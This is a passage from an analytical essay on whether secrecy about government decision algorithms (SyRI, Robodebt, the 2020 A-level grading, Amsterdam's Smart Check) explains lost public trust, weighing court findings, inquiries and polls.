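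In February 2020 the court ruled that the law breached the right to private life, partly because SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It also objected to the quantity of data and to the lack of an independent check before each project. But it didn't order the state to publish the model, and it left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for secrecy. Giving an inspector confidential access might therefore have met part of the court's objection. The government didn't appeal.

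The judges also reasoned that people who don't trust the state to protect their privacy will be less willing to give it data, but that fighting fraud maintains support for social security. Both ideas are plausible, but the court cited no survey for either. Unfortunately, nobody appears to have measured trust before and after SyRI, the case that comes closest to showing how secrecy affects trust when there are no proven victims.

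### Robodebt

The arithmetic in Australia's Robodebt scheme was easy to follow. The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports an income of zero while on benefits. Her yearly income is 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 dollars, and averaging gives:

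26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight

The scheme would treat her as having hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits and demand repayment. The error is worst for people with irregular work, such as a cleaner with two part-time jobs.

The notices didn't make this calculation clear to the people who received them. More importantly, the public didn't know that officials had received legal advice casting doubt on the method. The public inquiry heard that officials ignored such advice (The New Daily, 2023).

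Benefit recipients and journalists worked out what was happening fairly quickly, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). The government continued it until November 2019. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*), but it didn't publish those decisions, so one person's victory did little for the next person with the same problem.

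The government wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement the following year.

In July 2023 the royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Australian Government, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commissioner also found that it had "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system" (Australian Academy of the Humanities). This is a serious finding, made after hundreds of hours of testimony, but it isn't a measurement. No survey seems to have tracked recipients' trust from before the scheme until after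 it.

### A published method that still lost public confidence

The grading of England's A-levels in 2020 is a problem for the theory that people lose trust because of secrecy. The pandemic had closed the exam halls, so teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical formula, not machine learning, to calculate how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from its results in earlier years, and assigned the grades in rank order. In an example in HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a school with 53 geography students is allocated a set of grades that includes four A*s, the top grade. A brilliant student at a school that had never had an A* might miss one because of earlier students' results.

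Ofqual hid much less than the Dutch or Australian authorities did. It consulted on its approach in the spring and published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day. HEPI, a higher education think tank, was able to criticise the method three days earlier. But HEPI also complained that the government and Ofqual presented the results as based on teachers' assessments, when the formula often overrode them. Duong adds in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that people needed to know how likely a grade was to be correct, and that this figure was missing from the public debate. O'Neill had warned that people can deceive in public, and a long technical report does little to correct a misleading summary.

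When students received their results on 13 August, about 40 per cent of grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted, and some students lost university places. Four days later Ofqual abandoned the model and let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

Ofqual had a legal duty to promote public confidence in qualifications, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Its chair, Roger Taylor, told a House of Commons committee that grades had to be valid, maintain standards from year to year and command public confidence. In March 2021 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that winning public confidence would have been extremely difficult with any model in the circumstances. It also found that the exam regulators hadn't fully communicated the limits of their models.

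In polls taken just after the withdrawal, three-quarters of Britons thought the government had handled the matter badly (Walker, 2020, *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?*). Forty per cent said the education secretary should resign, while one in five thought he should stay (PoliticsHome, *Pressure on Gavin Williamson as poll shows almost half of Brits think*). These are judgements about ministers, and nobody had asked the same questions before results day.

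That winter, Ofqual commissioned a survey of 3,078 people. Booth reports in Schools Week that only 27 per cent agreed that GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16, were trusted in 2020, while 75 per cent said the same of a normal year. However, both figures come from the same survey, so they compare two opinions held at the same time.

The algorithm may not be the main reason for the gap, either. Ofqual dropped the model three days before GCSE results came out, so no pupil received a GCSE grade that the model had lowered. Distrust could have spread from the A-levels, but people may also have doubted the generous teacher grades that replaced the model's, or any qualification without an exam. In August, two-thirds of voters were confident in grading by teachers. Many of them had apparently changed their minds by December, or had always thought that teachers' grades were merely better than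 the alternative.

Publication didn't prevent the loss of confidence, and it may have made the objection clearer by showing students that their school's past results counted against them. But openness also let people identify the problem at once, and the government reversed its decision within days, whereas Robodebt lasted for years.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do almost everything that critics of such systems recommend. From 2021 it developed Smart Check, a model that learned from past cases and used 15 data points to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* calls it an "explainable boosting machine", a type of machine learning that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that people can see how much each one affects the score.

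The City of Amsterdam was largely open about Smart Check. In the national algorithm register, it described the data and the role of the employee who checked each result, and reported an analysis of bias. It also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the idea, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

In the first tests the model was biased against migrants and men, and Amsterdam corrected this by giving some of the past cases more weight. When the city then tried the model on real applications, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women, and the city dropped the system. The public learned the details in 2025, when MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* published an investigation. In response to their records request, Amsterdam had given them several versions of the model and data on its results for real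 applicants (Rainforest Journalism Fund).

Some applicants in the pilot probably faced unnecessary investigations, but the harm was nothing like that of the childcare scandal. The city itself officially concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective enough. Nobody seems to have polled residents, or even the applicants in the pilot, on whether the experiment changed their trust in the city.

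Transparency worked as a safeguard in Amsterdam, because the city found the fault early and stopped. If the city also hoped that openness would produce a fair model or win over the people it affected, that failed. Even the early discovery was only partly due to publication. The register entry was reassuring about bias, and even a perfectly clear model wouldn't have let readers predict how it would treat next year's applicants. The decisive steps were measuring the results in a live trial and being willing to act when they were bad.

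Rotterdam's experience shows why other cities may not want to disclose their algorithms. For an investigation of welfare algorithms, Lighthouse Reports (2023) contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. Under threat of legal action, the city later handed over the model itself. The journalists could then examine the model in detail, and Rotterdam became the main subject of a series called Suspicion Machines. Cities that refused avoided that kind of scrutiny, so if residents judge cities by the headlines, the most open ones will look the worst.

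### How much of the distrust secrecy explains

Sorting the cases by secrecy and by harm shows where the evidence is missing.

| | Many people harmed | No widespread harm established |
|---|---|---|
| Method secret or unexplained | Childcare benefits: ratings of the authority fell. Robodebt: an inquiry found lost trust, but there are no before-and-after figures | SyRI: nobody measured trust |
| Method published | A-level grades: most people disapproved, and few thought that year's GCSEs were trusted | Smart Check: nobody measured trust |

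Isolating the effect of secrecy would require comparing the two cases in the right-hand column, and there are no data for either. The cases in the left-hand column suggest that unfair results can reduce public confidence in an authority whether or not it publishes its method. They can't show whether secrecy makes the loss larger, because they differ in too many other ways. Losing a university place for four days isn't much like losing a home, and the polls used different questions.

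Robodebt also doesn't fit the table well. The scheme was no longer technically opaque once outsiders understood the calculation, yet it went on for three more years. During that time, the larger problem was that officials wouldn't accept what critics, lawyers and a tribunal had told them. Publishing the formula earlier might have helped some people challenge their debts, but it wouldn't have made officials willing to stop the scheme.

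The remedies people asked for in the Netherlands suggest something similar. Among Kanne and Driessen's respondents who wanted politicians and officials to face further consequences, 59 per cent said government should become more humane, the most popular answer, and 57 per cent wanted an end to checks based on ethnic origin. The list of answers included better laws and stricter oversight by parliament but no option about explaining decisions or disclosing algorithms, so this doesn't prove that people were indifferent to openness. When the Dutch government later held discussions with affected parents and other citizens, they asked for more transparency, as well as recognition, a commemoration of the scandal and a government better able to correct itself. *Vertrekken vanuit vertrouwen* (Bal and Stok, 2024), an essay commissioned by the tax authority, likewise stresses sincere listening and real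 acknowledgement.

I think opacity did most of its damage by allowing unfair treatment to continue. A-level students learned their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' grades, so they could see within hours that they shared a problem. A Dutch parent with an unexplained demand for repayment had nothing to compare it with, and might reasonably have assumed that the mistake was her own. The caseworker who reviewed her file was best placed to notice a pattern, but couldn't see why the model had flagged it either. I think giving reasons to parents and caseworkers would have helped more than publishing the model's code.

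Distrust also didn't closely match institutions' responsibility for the harm. At the end of 2022, only 25 per cent of Dutch people had confidence in parliament, but almost 80 per cent had confidence in the judiciary (Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*). Yet the country's highest administrative court had upheld the harsh repayment rules until 2019. The public may have blamed politicians for the law that judges applied, or not noticed the judges' role.

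All of these cases are also well known because something went wrong. Opaque systems rarely make the news when they work well or when the harm they do is never discovered, so a list of scandals can't show how often secrecy leads to distrust.

None of these polls included questions about AI either. They measured trust in ministers, tax officials and exams. In their comments to Kanne and Driessen, respondents blamed politicians, civil servants and judges for a state that treats its citizens as suspects. Some of them may also have become warier of automated decisions, since experiments have found that people generalise from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms.
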